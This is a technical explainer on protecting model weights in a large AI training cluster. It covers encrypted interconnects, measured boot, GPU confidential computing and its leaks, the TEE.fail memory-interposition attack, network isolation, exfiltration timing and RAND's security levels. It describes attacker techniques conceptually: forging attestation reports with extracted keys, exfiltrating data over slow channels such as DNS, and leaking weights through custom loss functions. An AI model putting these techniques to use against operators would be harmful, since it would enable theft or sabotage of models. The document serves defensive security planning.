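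The card usually gets a new device key every day and keeps the previous one so that existing connections keep working. Applications have to reconnect before the next key change, which the example job would normally do when it restarts.

PSP does not establish who the peer is. It has no standard way to exchange keys, so the ranks would first have to identify each other by other means, such as TLS. The Linux interface supports PSP only for TCP connections and only with a suitable network card, so it could protect the job's start-up traffic but not RDMA transfers. Some RDMA cards support PSP themselves, and an operator would need these to protect the gradients.

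### Ultra Ethernet's group keys

Ultra Ethernet is a newer network standard for AI and high-performance computing, developed by a consortium of chip makers, network companies and operators. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) explains that every message carries a job number, which the receiver uses to decide whether the sender may write to a queue. A trusted entity has to assign these numbers because a job number alone does not authenticate the sender.

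An optional security layer authenticates packets sent between network endpoints. The operator groups the endpoints into a secure domain, which can cover one job or several. A management service gives all members the same domain key and changes it when members join or leave. The layer adds a header of 12 or 16 bytes and a 16-byte tag to each packet, which together add up to 0.8 percent to a packet carrying 4,096 bytes of data.

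Members can encrypt with the domain key directly or derive a separate key for each sender. A large job almost has to use separate keys, because a key is safe for only a certain number of packets, between 2²⁷ (134 million) and 2³⁴·⁵ (24 billion) depending on the assumptions. The example job sends about 30 billion packets in one gradient exchange, so ranks sharing one key would exceed even the higher limit in a single step. A rank with its own key that takes one step every ten seconds would reach the lower limit in 12 minutes and the higher one in about 36 hours. The cards can derive the next key automatically from the packet counter.

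The design does not trust the switches, and its developers call this a "zero trust" model. However, heise online's *Ultra Ethernet is ready* points out that each member of a group trusts all the others. Separate sender keys do not change this, because any member with the domain key can compute them all. A card maker could limit the damage by keeping the domain key where the host cannot read it and having the card fill in the sender's address. An intruder with root access to a node could then send packets only under that node's address. Switches that sum gradients would also need the key.

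The standard is still changing. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium published the first version in June 2025 and had revised it three times by July 2026, according to its *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026). In January 2026, it corrected the example code that constructs the 256-bit domain key because the code did not match the reference implementation, according to its *UE Specification 1.0.2 release notes* (2026). Two cards that construct the key differently cannot read each other's packets.

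### What runs at current speeds

Google's card has encrypted traffic in hardware at 100 gigabits a second in production since 2020. Newer training clusters use 400- or 800-gigabit links, and the evidence for encryption at these speeds comes largely from vendors. Rambus offers chip designs for Ultra Ethernet's security layer at up to 1.6 terabits a second. Broadcom (2026) lists PSP and Ultra Ethernet's group keys among the security options for AI networks, and the company sells an 800-gigabit card. This vendor evidence doesn't show that an operator has turned encryption on in a large training run.

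| Design | What a valid key shows about the sender | Reported speed | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted MPI | It belongs to the job, or is a particular rank | Depends on spare processor cores | Research libraries |
| sRDMA | It is at the other end of this connection | No figure for current links | Research prototype |
| 1RMA | It is a particular process on a particular host | 100 gigabits a second | Google's production data centers |
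| PSP | It is at the other end of this connection | Depends on the card | Linux support for TCP; some RDMA cards |
| Ultra Ethernet | It belongs to the secure domain | Up to 1.6 terabits a second in chip designs | Vendor products |

Some older protocols can also run fast enough. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* reports that IPsec and MACsec, which usually protects a single cable, can both reach terabits a second, but that they lack features and do not scale well enough for the networks that connect racks. A presentation at Netdev, a Linux networking conference, describes a programmable card that applies MACsec to containers' RDMA traffic without changes to the programs inside them. However, MACsec identifies the device at the other end, not the process.

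Two measurements from 2026 are of limited help in estimating the overhead of encryption. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* reports that a programmable switch encrypted RDMA traffic faster than a processor did. The test used a 40-gigabit card, and the processor ran a Python script, which is far slower than a good encryption library. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* found that encrypting the links between four accelerators reduced all-reduce bandwidth from 185 to 156 GB/s, about 16 percent. Those links were NVLink, so the result does not show how much encryption would slow the network between nodes.

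If encryption on that network also cut bandwidth by 16 percent, a rank of the example job would need 0.18 seconds to send its gradient instead of 0.15. This would add about 0.3 percent to a ten-second step, even if the rank did no other work while sending. A job with expert parallelism could lose more time, because its ranks exchange many small messages and often have to wait for them.

### Zero trust and a compromised rank

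In their draft for NIST, Guo and Tomlinson write that zero trust prevents an attacker from stealing the model "even if one component is compromised". This claim is too strong, because an attacker could still steal the model through a compromised component that needs access to it to do its work.

The claim is most plausible for a compute node in the example job, where strict identity checks and separate permissions could limit an intruder to the node's own 31 GB of weights.

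If the developer uses full sharding alone, the other ranks send the compromised node all 2 TB in every step. The node's certificate will be valid each time they check it. The operator can't refuse the node this access without stopping training. The same problem arises if the node is allowed to read complete checkpoints. An intruder who controls the scheduler or the identity server can obtain valid identities for his own processes.

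Sabotage is also a possible harm, along with theft. In the earlier example of four workers, authentication would prove that the saboteur's −7 came from the fourth worker and that nobody had altered it on the way, but the average gradient would still be −1. To reject the −7, the other workers need a robust aggregation rule or a second computation to compare it with.

Singhvi and colleagues acknowledge in *1RMA* that someone with root on a host can pose as any process there, and that their design does little to prevent this. Their main answer is to detect the intruder sooner by changing keys often. The intruder then has to authenticate repeatedly, and each attempt leaves a record that the operator can inspect. But the records of a captured rank may look normal, because a legitimate rank renews its keys just as often.

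Defenders of per-process identities can accept all this, because identities also help an operator trace a bad value, remove its sender and restrict what each rank may do.

Tracing a wrong value to its source is hard because a rank in a ring passes on sums that include other ranks' values. If rank D receives a wrong sum from rank C, the tag shows that C sent it, but C may have received a wrong value from B. To find the first error, the operator has to know what each rank received and sent, and recompute some of the work. Guo and Tomlinson recommend monitoring communication between processes for anomalies. Records are much more useful for this if each entry names a rank that others cannot impersonate.

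A tag also can't settle a dispute between C and D, since both have the key and either could have made the tag. C's signature can, because only C has the private key needed to make it. Signing all 1.9 million packets in a gradient exchange would take far too long. But in a ring of 32, each rank sends only 62 chunks of 122 MB, and it could sign a hash of each chunk. Hashing them at 1 GB a second would take 7.6 seconds, so the job would need to use several processor cores or sign only a sample of the chunks. The signatures could also expose a rank that sends different versions of a finished chunk to different peers.

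Once the operator has identified a bad node, expelling it is easier if each node has its own identity. The server stops renewing the node's certificates, and the other ranks close their connections to it. With a group key, the management service has to give the remaining 2,047 nodes a new key. Ultra Ethernet receivers can hold old and new keys at the same time, so the change need not interrupt the job. The greater difficulty is that, with a group key, the operator may not know which member to expel.

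Narrower permissions limit which ranks an intruder can reach, even before anyone detects the intrusion. The operator knows from the job's layout which 32,512 pairs of ranks need to exchange data over the network, so each rank can refuse connections from any rank it doesn't need. Apart from the start-up exchange with rank 0, a captured node could then connect to at most 32 ranks on four other nodes, instead of 16,376 ranks on 2,047 nodes.

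## Attestation and confidential computing

A rank's certificate identifies the rank to its peers but doesn't identify the program it is running, so the certificate stays valid after an intruder has altered that program. Attestation partly solves this problem by providing hardware-signed evidence of which firmware and software a machine has loaded. Confidential computing is also meant to prevent even the machine's administrator from accessing a program's memory.

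### Measured boot, stage by stage

Measured boot relies on hashes and a small protected chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). When a node starts, its unchangeable root of trust hashes the boot firmware and sends the hash to the TPM before starting the firmware. The firmware does the same for the boot loader, and the boot loader does the same for the operating system's kernel. The kernel can then do the same for the image that contains the training program.

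Software cannot write to the TPM's registers freely. It can only extend them, which means that the TPM combines the new hash with the register's current value, hashes the two together and stores the result:

new value = H(old value, hash of the next stage)

The register starts at 0. If the firmware, boot loader and kernel have the hashes *f*, *b* and *k*, it ends at H(H(H(0, *f*), *b*), *k*). If an intruder has altered the boot loader, the altered code's hash goes into the register before the code runs, so the code cannot keep it out. The code can add more hashes afterwards, but only a restart clears the register, and there is no practical way to find hashes that would bring it back to the expected value.

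Before the node joins the job, a verifier, which is a server that the job's owner trusts, checks this record. It sends the node a random number so the node can't reuse an old report, and the TPM signs this number together with its register values. The verifier checks the signature and compares the values with a list of approved ones. If they match, it releases the secrets the node needs, such as the key that decrypts the checkpoint. Measured boot doesn't stop altered software from running, so it protects the job only if a node is useless without those secrets.

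The same attestation report can strengthen a rank's identity. After it starts, the node creates a new key pair and includes a hash of the public key in the signed report. The certificate server issues a certificate for that key only if the report passes verification, so the certificate identifies the rank and shows that its node loaded approved software. An intruder who forwards another node's report can't use the resulting certificate, because he lacks the matching private key. An intruder who controls the scheduler can't forge a report, because the scheduler can't produce the TPM's signature.

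### What an approved measurement misses

A matching hash, like a valid signature, does not show that software is safe. The BMC firmware with the login flaw would have passed this check on all 2,048 nodes, and so would an image that already contained a malicious package when the owner approved it.

The component that produces the evidence can also have a flaw. AMD (2026) disclosed in May that an administrator on the host might be able to run code in the security processor of some EPYC server chips. This processor signs the reports for AMD's confidential computing, so the administrator might be able to falsify them. A verifier can reject reports from unpatched firmware, but only after someone has found the flaw.

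An attestation report also describes software as it was when it loaded. An intruder who exploits a flaw in a running program changes its memory without changing any file the node has measured. Restarting the node clears such changes and creates a new record. The example job runs for about three hours between restarts. If a full node restart took ten minutes, restarting all the nodes each time the job stopped would use more than 5 percent of the run, while restarting them once a day would use 0.7 percent.

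Some devices may be missing from the record, because each stage measures only what its developers programmed it to measure. A node could therefore contain a network card with malicious firmware and still produce a report that shows no problems. Petrie and Aarne also warn that someone with physical access can sometimes disturb a chip's supply voltage so that it accepts unsigned firmware. If that firmware makes the first measurement, the rest of the record cannot be trusted.

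### Protected memory on the processor

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to stop someone who gains root on a node after it boots from reading its memory, which measured boot cannot do. On servers, a TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine, a complete operating system whose memory the host cannot read. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Gu and colleagues explain that the processor gives each virtual machine its own temporary key, encrypts data sent to the memory chips, and decrypts it on the way back. The processor also signs reports about the virtual machine.

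In the example job, each node would run its eight ranks inside a confidential virtual machine. An intruder with root on the host, or with control of a BMC that can read the host's memory, would see only encrypted data. The intruder could still switch the node off, because these designs do not protect availability. A malicious package in the training image would run inside the protected area. The TEE would hide it from the operator's monitoring tools on the host.

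### Joining the processor to the GPU

During training, the weights are mostly in the accelerators. NVIDIA introduced the first commercial GPU trusted execution environment (TEE) with Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. The GPU doesn't encrypt the weights in its own memory, because its arithmetic circuits need to read them. NVIDIA relies instead on the difficulty of probing memory inside the chip's package and on a firewall that blocks access from the host.

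Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading about 4.2 million positions in the address range that the host uses to control an H100. With protection on, 99.78 percent of them returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. NVIDIA does not publish what these registers do, so the team could not tell whether leaving them readable is dangerous.

The virtual machine and the GPU communicate over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices. Both treat this connection as untrusted. They first agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. To send data, the virtual machine encrypts it and places it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both sides can reach. The GPU copies the data from the buffer and decrypts it inside its protected memory.

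The virtual machine must also check that the GPU is genuine. NVIDIA fuses a secret into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU derives its signing key from this secret and from measurements of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different key. The GPU's report has room for 64 hashes of its firmware and settings. The verifier compares them with reference values from NVIDIA and checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates involved. If everything matches, the user can let the GPU accept work.

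With this arrangement, the owner no longer has to trust the host's administrators to keep the weights secret. He still has to trust several others:

| Who remains trusted | What they could do if dishonest or compromised |
|---|---|
| The makers of the processor and the GPU | Build in a way around the protection, or certify a false chip |
| Whoever signs the firmware, usually the same companies | Sign a malicious version that every device accepts |
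| The publisher of reference values and revocations | Approve bad firmware, or keep good nodes from starting |
| Whoever runs the verifier | Release the job's keys to any machine |
| Whoever builds the virtual machine and training image | Put malicious code inside the protected area |

### Where data still leaks between processor and GPU

Gu and colleagues examined six paths that data take between the virtual machine and an H100. On the path for management commands, the driver encrypts the contents of each command but not the headers or the pointers that mark the next command to read. Someone who controls the host can therefore watch the GPU's management activity and may be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands by changing the pointers, but cannot forge their contents.

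The path for erasing memory has a similar weakness. The GPU checks a signature on each erase command, but the completion signal it sends back is unprotected. A host could tamper with that signal and might convince the driver that the GPU had erased memory when it had not. Smaller leaks included the duration of some transfers, which hinted at their size. The team reported all its findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the exposed headers, pointers and signals.

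Gu and colleagues did not obtain any weights or training data from these leaks. Weights and data travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. The relevant parts of CUDA are closed source, so the researchers could see which keys it requested but had to infer how it used them. They also tested only one GPU at a time, so they could not examine the exchange between GPUs.

### The cost of encrypted gradient exchange

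Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, estimated the overhead of protecting the data that GPUs exchange during training. They trained six models with data parallelism: two image classifiers, two versions of the language model BERT and two of GPT-2. They assumed that an attacker could tap NVLink, so the GPUs had to encrypt everything they sent to one another.

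On four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average with protection as without it, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. On eight GPUs, it took about 16 times as long on average and 81.8 times as long for GPT-2 XL.

Most of this time went into encrypting and authenticating gradients. In each of the 2(*n* − 1) steps of a ring all-reduce, a GPU encrypts the chunk it sends and decrypts the chunk it receives, so it performs 4(*n* − 1) cryptographic operations in total. PyTorch splits the gradients into many portions so that GPUs can exchange some while still computing others. For GPT-2 XL, this meant 142 all-reduces in each training step, so each of four GPUs performed 4 × 3 × 142 = 1,704 operations. ResNet-50, an image classifier, needed only five all-reduces per step, or 60 operations per GPU.

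Lee and colleagues increased the portion size from 44 to 430 megabytes, which cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9. Encryption took 60 percent longer per transfer, but total encryption time fell by about 90 percent. With these larger portions, protected training of GPT-2 XL took 1.62 times as long as unprotected training on two GPUs and 3.03 times as long on four. Doubling the portion size to about 860 megabytes worsened performance, because it saved only one more transfer. In a test of full sharding on two GPUs, protection added 21 percent to training time.

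These slowdowns are a poor guide to performance on current hardware. NVIDIA had not released suitable drivers for encrypted exchange between several GPUs, so the team emulated the encryption with its own programs, which ran on the GPUs' general computing units. When the team checked the emulation against a real H100 TEE, training times differed by at most 16 percent for the image classifiers and by 1.3 percent on average for the language models. But that check used a single GPU, so it did not cover the exchange of gradients between GPUs. The GPT-2 models also processed only one example per GPU at a time, which left little computation relative to communication. The count of operations applies more generally. In the example job's rings of 32, each all-reduce would need 124 operations per rank.

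### Encrypted links in newer hardware

On Hopper, NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode places eight GPUs and four NVLink switches under one confidential virtual machine and leaves the NVLink connections unencrypted to improve performance. The verifier checks the switches as well as the GPUs, but the owner has to trust that nobody is tapping the links inside the server.

Blackwell, the next generation, has circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to a reply in the NVIDIA Developer Forums thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. The software came later than the chip, and in August 2025 NVIDIA's release notes (2025) listed confidential computing on Blackwell's B200 only for single GPUs. A forum user has since reported that it works on systems with eight B200s.

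NVIDIA markets Blackwell as the first GPU capable of TEE-I/O, which would let a GPU read a virtual machine's private memory directly, without a staging buffer. NVIDIA's software has lagged behind that claim. Gu and colleagues found from a later driver's notes that Hopper and Blackwell both still used staging buffers. Linux gained its first support for encrypting the PCIe link only in February 2026.

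Outside measurements support NVIDIA's speed claims for some workloads. NVIDIA says that protected inference (running finished models) reaches up to 98 percent of normal performance. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work with and without protection on B200s in the same host, and found that inference lost only a few percent of its throughput if the system was set up correctly. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication on the newer B300 ran at 99.8 percent of normal speed, and that the remaining loss came from transfers between the virtual machine and the GPU. Phala sells confidential computing, so it has an interest in a good result.

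Public evidence on Blackwell is recent and limited. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves models from TEEs, looked for measurements in June 2026 and found none. The most relevant figure for training is the 16 percent drop in all-reduce bandwidth when four Blackwell GPUs encrypted their links. The emulated results on Hopper were much worse.

| Hardware | Links between accelerators | NVIDIA's claim | Evidence from others |
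|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, eight GPUs | Not encrypted | Better performance without encryption | Large slowdowns when researchers emulated encryption |
| Blackwell, up to eight GPUs | Encrypted by the link hardware | Up to 98 percent of normal inference performance | A few percent lost in inference; 16 percent less all-reduce bandwidth on four GPUs |
| Vera Rubin, 72 GPUs in a rack | Encrypted throughout the rack | First TEE that covers a whole rack | No independent measurements yet |

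The newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected area to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among the rack's 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and NVIDIA says the system is in full production. The example job would fill 228 of these racks, and much of its gradient traffic would therefore still have to pass from one protected area to another.

Traffic between protected areas is the hardest part of confidential computing for a large training job. In an ordinary cluster, the network card reads gradients straight from GPU memory. Petrie and Aarne point out that NVIDIA's confidential computing blocks other companies' devices from doing this, and that NVIDIA may have to change this to make protection across many nodes efficient. Until then, gradients have to pass through the processor's trusted execution environment, and Lee and colleagues expect encryption at that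 step to become the main bottleneck.

A TEE on every node would probably slow the example job far more than the published inference figures suggest, even though more processor cores could speed up the encryption and computation could hide some of the delay. NVIDIA has claimed that a processor can encrypt about 4 GB a second for this purpose. At that rate per rank, encrypting the 7.6 GB that each rank sends in a gradient exchange would take 1.9 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds to send it without protection. The processor would also have to decrypt the data from the GPU before encrypting it for the network, and do the reverse with the data it receives. These four passes would take roughly 7.6 seconds of a ten-second step.

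### Physical attacks on encrypted memory

The processor's side of confidential computing has a weakness that encrypting the GPU's links would not fix. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that read a server's encrypted memory traffic using a small device placed between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on DDR4, an older kind of memory, and TEE.fail was the first to work on DDR5, which current servers use.

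The TEE.fail attack requires physical access to the host and control of its operating system kernel. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as a three-minute attack. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the equipment from second-hand parts for less than 1,000 dollars, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about 170,000 dollars. The Hacker News (2025) reported no known use of the attack outside research.

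The attack exploits a compromise that processor makers accepted when they extended memory encryption from 512 megabytes to as much as a terabyte. The newer encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. An observer who recognizes a repeated ciphertext can learn something about the data without decrypting them. Chuang and colleagues recovered one of an Intel processor's secret attestation keys by observing it sign a single report, even though the machine was fully up to date.

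Researchers who obtained an attestation signing key could use it to sign a false report for any computer. They also passed NVIDIA's check while running their programs without any protection, by presenting a genuine report from an NVIDIA GPU in another machine as their own. On AMD's latest server processors, they extracted a signing key from a confidential virtual machine, despite a recent AMD feature meant to hide encrypted data from the host.

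The attack requires physical access to a processor, but it threatens a training cluster even if the attacker can't enter the data center. He can buy a server with the same kind of processor, extract its attestation key at home, and use that key to forge attestations for any machine he has compromised remotely. A verifier that accepts every genuine Intel processor would then release the job's keys to him.

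Intel's notice about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also said it cannot change the encryption on existing processors with an update. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise calls the attack out of scope and says AMD plans no fix. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reported that NVIDIA had acknowledged the findings and was preparing a statement.

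A flaw that is out of scope may still be fixed. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that the company also placed outside its threat model because it needs physical access, yet AMD released firmware against it. Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for an owner who trusts the data center's staff and mainly fears remote intruders. It is much less reassuring for an owner who rents machines, since a TEE is supposed to protect him from the people who run them. The threat model that Gu and colleagues describe for NVIDIA's system includes attackers with physical access to the host, but the GPU's protection depends on a processor whose maker excludes physical attacks.

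Chuang and colleagues recommend checking where a processor is, or accepting only specific processors known to be in a secure place. A company that trains in its own data center can easily list its own chips. If it accepts only those chips, a key from a server bought elsewhere would be useless, although a key from one of the listed chips would still work.

### Checking 2,048 nodes

If each GPU and each confidential virtual machine produces one report, the example job needs 16,384 + 2,048 = 18,432 reports at each start, or about 13 million over 720 starts in 90 days. On Hopper systems in Protected PCIe mode, four switches per node would add 8,192 reports at each start.

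At 10 milliseconds per report, one processor core could check all 18,432 reports in about three minutes, and 32 cores could do it in six seconds. If the approved image includes the program that checks the GPUs, each virtual machine can check its own eight GPUs, and the owner's server then has to check only the 2,048 virtual machines.

The start also depends on services outside the cluster. If the verifier cannot reach NVIDIA's revocation server, it cannot confirm that the GPUs' certificates are still valid. The owner should decide in advance whether to accept a revocation response from the day before, because every minute of waiting uses up 273 accelerator-hours.

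If a node fails the check, the verifier withholds the node's keys, and the node's eight ranks cannot join the job. Their copy of the model is then missing a pipeline stage, so the job can either start with a spare node or run with 31 copies, which reduces its throughput by 3 percent. The operator should keep the failed node's report because the mismatched hash shows which component differs, and therefore whether reinstalling the operating system is likely to fix the problem.

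Most failures would probably have innocent causes, such as a node missing a firmware update. If one node in a thousand failed for such reasons, the example job would have about two failures at every start. After seeing this 720 times, operators may begin to let failed nodes in by hand, and could let in an intruder's node too. It would be worse if an update reached the cluster before the list of approved hashes was updated, because all 2,048 nodes would fail at once.

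### Replacing a node during a run

Nodes also fail during a training run. If Meta had replaced a node after every hardware interruption of its Llama 3 run, it would have replaced about six a day. A person or an automated system therefore has to be available to approve new nodes at night.

The scheduler can choose the spare, but the owner's verifier should approve it, which it can do automatically. The spare restarts into the approved image, creates a new key pair and sends its attestation reports to the verifier. If the reports pass, the verifier has the certificate server issue certificates for the missing ranks that are valid only for this start. The verifier releases the key to the checkpoint last, so the spare holds no weights that could be stolen until it has passed these checks.

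Anyone who takes over the verifier can therefore admit their own machines. The owner can limit this risk by signing the list of approved software and chips before the run with a key kept offline. A new node's peers can then check its reports against the signed list themselves. In the example job, a node exchanges data with at most four others, so a replacement requires few extra checks. A compromised peer could skip its check, but this would expose only data that the peer could already leak.

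A list of approved chips makes replacements slower. A cluster with 2,048 nodes and 64 spare nodes, each with two processors and eight GPUs, contains 21,120 chips, and someone has to record the identity of each one when it arrives. At six replacements a day, the spares would run out in about 11 days unless technicians returned repaired nodes to the pool. A repaired node may have a new GPU that isn't on the list, and the owner has to approve it with an offline key. The technician who installed the GPU should not be the only person who vouches for it.

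## Limiting what a compromised node can reach

An intruder can take over a node an hour after it passes every attestation check, so an operator has to assume that some node with genuine credentials is hostile. In the example job, an intruder on such a node already has 31 GB of weights and can falsify the node's share of the gradients. The operator can still try to keep the intruder from reaching the rest of the model, the management servers and the internet.

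### Separate networks

A cluster's separate networks for gradients, storage and baseboard management controllers (BMCs) limit what an intruder can reach only if no machine passes traffic between networks. Every compute node is connected to all three, so an intruder with root on a node can try to use it as a bridge.

In their draft overlay for NIST, Guo and colleagues recommend that administrators enter the management zone through an approved gateway, on a path that ordinary users do not share. They also say that access rights in one zone may not carry over automatically to another. Users can read and write files through a storage service, but they cannot log in to the storage servers. An intruder with a researcher's account would then need a flaw in the gateway or the storage service to get further.

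Partition keys can keep other machines off the gradient network, but they normally let the job's own 2,048 nodes contact one another. The management network can have much stricter rules, because BMCs have no reason to communicate with each other. Many switches can block traffic between ports, so that each BMC can reach only the management servers. An intruder who captured one BMC could then not attack the other 2,047 directly, though he could still reach them all if he captured a management server.

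### A firewall outside the host

An intruder with root can turn off a firewall that runs in the node's operating system. The operator can instead run the firewall on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. The host's traffic passes through the card, and the operator sets the card's rules over the management network. The operator must also disable the host's access to the card's settings, or the intruder could use the host to rewrite the rules.

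These rules can be short because a training job's traffic is predictable. In the example job, each node needs to exchange gradients and activations with at most four others. It also needs to reach the scheduler, the storage service and, at start-up, the node that runs rank 0. The card can drop all other traffic. It can also put the node's true address on every packet and limit how fast the node sends data to storage.

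If each node had eight network cards for gradients and one for storage, the operator would need 18,432 DPUs to cover them all. The operator could instead buy 2,048 DPUs for the storage network and rely on switch filters for the gradient network.

A DPU also has firmware, and a flaw in that firmware would probably exist on every node. The DPU can't filter NVLink traffic, which never passes through it, and it would let a compromised node send a false gradient to a permitted peer.

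### Permissions for data and checkpoints

Most nodes in the example job don't need the training data. The first pipeline stage reads the text, and the last stage needs it to compute the loss. With 32 copies of the model, 64 nodes need the data. The storage service can give those nodes read-only access and refuse the other 1,984, so an intruder on any node cannot alter the data for later steps.

Checkpoints need different rules, because every node has to write its part. Guo and Tomlinson note that object storage, which many AI data centers use, supports just two basic operations, storing an object and retrieving it. The service can let a node store new objects but not replace or delete old ones. An intruder could then write false weights into the next checkpoint but not damage earlier ones. Each node also needs a storage quota, or an intruder could fill the system and prevent every other node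 from saving its work.

Reading checkpoints is the greater risk, since they contain the whole model. The service could let each node read back only its own share, which is about 6.8 GB of a 14 TB checkpoint. That is enough for a restart because the node can get its remaining weights from its peers in the other copies of the model. This becomes harder when the job restarts with 31 copies instead of 32, because each node then needs pieces that other nodes wrote. A trusted service would have to divide the checkpoint again.

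Credentials that expire quickly help once the operator has expelled a node, but an intruder still on the node can renew them. With a fast link, an intruder can also copy 2 TB of data many times before a ten-minute storage credential expires, so which files the credential covers matters more than how quickly it expires.

### Approval by two people

A single administrator, or an intruder using that administrator's session, could undo most of these limits by changing the DPU rules, replacing the training image or giving a node access to the full checkpoint. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organization RAND (2024), addresses this risk and is based largely on interviews with 32 experts. For systems that should withstand organized criminals and insiders, it recommends that at least two people approve every change to sensitive code. It also recommends that several people,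 including a senior executive, approve each copy of the full weights, and that no more than 20 people be able to make such a copy.

RAND warns that such a rule fails if someone can bypass it, for example by editing files directly instead of using the approval tool. Anyone with root on the image server could replace the training image without asking a colleague. To prevent this, the machines that load the image should check for both signatures themselves.

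Waiting for two people is impractical for routine repairs, such as replacing a failed node at night. Software can handle these repairs if it can only choose from a list of approved spares and any change to the list needs approval from two people. Guo and Tomlinson also recommend human approval for critical actions. Since they count AI agents as insiders, accepting an agent as one of the two approvers would make little sense.

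### How long a theft takes

A thief who has gathered the whole model still has to get it out of the cluster. Two terabytes are 16 trillion bits, so the time depends on the speed of the exit:

| Speed of the exit | All 2 TB | 0.5 TB, at four bits per weight | 0.2 TB, a tenth of the full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits a second | 40 seconds | 10 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours | 4.4 hours |
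| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days | 19 days |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 570 years | 143 years | 57 years |

The smaller sizes matter because a thief does not need an exact copy. RAND points out that models still perform decently with four bits per weight instead of 16. If a model consists of many experts, a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises operators to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

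At 1 megabit a second, a thief could send out just under half of the full model during a 90-day run, or all of a four-bit copy in 46 days. The copy would have to come from a single saved checkpoint, because parts of the model taken weeks apart might not work together.

The speed limit has to apply to the cluster as a whole. If each of the 2,048 nodes could send 1 megabit a second to the outside, an intruder who controlled them all could remove 2 TB in a little over two hours. If the main exit allows 1 megabit a second but a forgotten connection on the BMC network allows 100, the theft takes 44 hours instead of 185 days. The limit also has to cover traffic that firewalls usually allow, such as the domain name lookups that carried stolen files out in the torchtriton attack.

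A training cluster can work with a slow exit because its results stay inside until the run ends. If the job sends its owner a 1,000-byte progress report after each ten-second step, the reports total 360 kilobytes an hour, which even the slowest exit in the table can carry. A cluster that serves users has to send out its answers as it produces them. For 100,000 simultaneous users who each receive 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, it needs 160 megabits a second. A thief who could use that whole connection would need 28 hours to copy the model out.

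The owner also has to move the finished model out eventually, and 185 days is too long for that. He could open a faster link for that one transfer, with the approvals RAND recommends for any full copy, or carry the model out on encrypted disks.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The objection about legitimate use is stronger for research than for a long training run, because researchers often need to inspect a model in ways nobody has planned. RAND suggests allowing each researcher 1 GB a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. An intruder who controlled all 50 could take 0.2 TB in four months.

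Exit limits also do little to protect smaller secrets. At 1 megabit a second, copying out one node's 31 GB of weights would take about three days, but 100 MB of training code would take only 13 minutes. A separate RAND report extends the organization's framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques behind a model. It concludes that these are far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads.

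### RAND's five security levels

The measures that RAND recommends depend on the attacker an owner wants to stop. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and each includes the measures of the levels below it:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures that affect a training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, records of every sensitive interaction |
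| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Separate machines for weights, restricted ways to access them, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Exit limits enforced by hardware, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware, eight layers |

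Training is one of five environments that RAND considers, alongside research, internal use, public services and copies run by customers. Some SL3 measures suit research better than training. For example, RAND suggests letting researchers send inputs and gradients through a model without being able to read its weights. Such an interface can still leak the weights if researchers may supply their own formula for the loss, because they can write one that returns the weights a few at a time.

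A rank in a training job has to read its weights to do its arithmetic, so the operator can only restrict the code that runs there. RAND recommends that code with access to weights use as little outside software as possible, and only well-established software. A typical training program uses PyTorch, NCCL plugins and many smaller packages, so it would have trouble meeting this standard. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows give full access to the weights.

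The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether an owner must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

RAND limited its security levels to theft, leaving out sabotage and interruption, so a cluster could meet a high level and still train a model that an intruder had altered. Some measures help against both theft and sabotage, such as regularly comparing the installed software with a protected reference copy, which RAND includes from SL3 upward.

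RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, part of the Institute for Security and Technology, has since been trying to make it possible. Its director said in a talk that it has about 40 people from across the industry. The task force wants American AI companies to have the option of deploying SL5 within three years, according to Thiergart (2025), in *Security*. IFP, a US think tank, has proposed a national effort toward the same goal.

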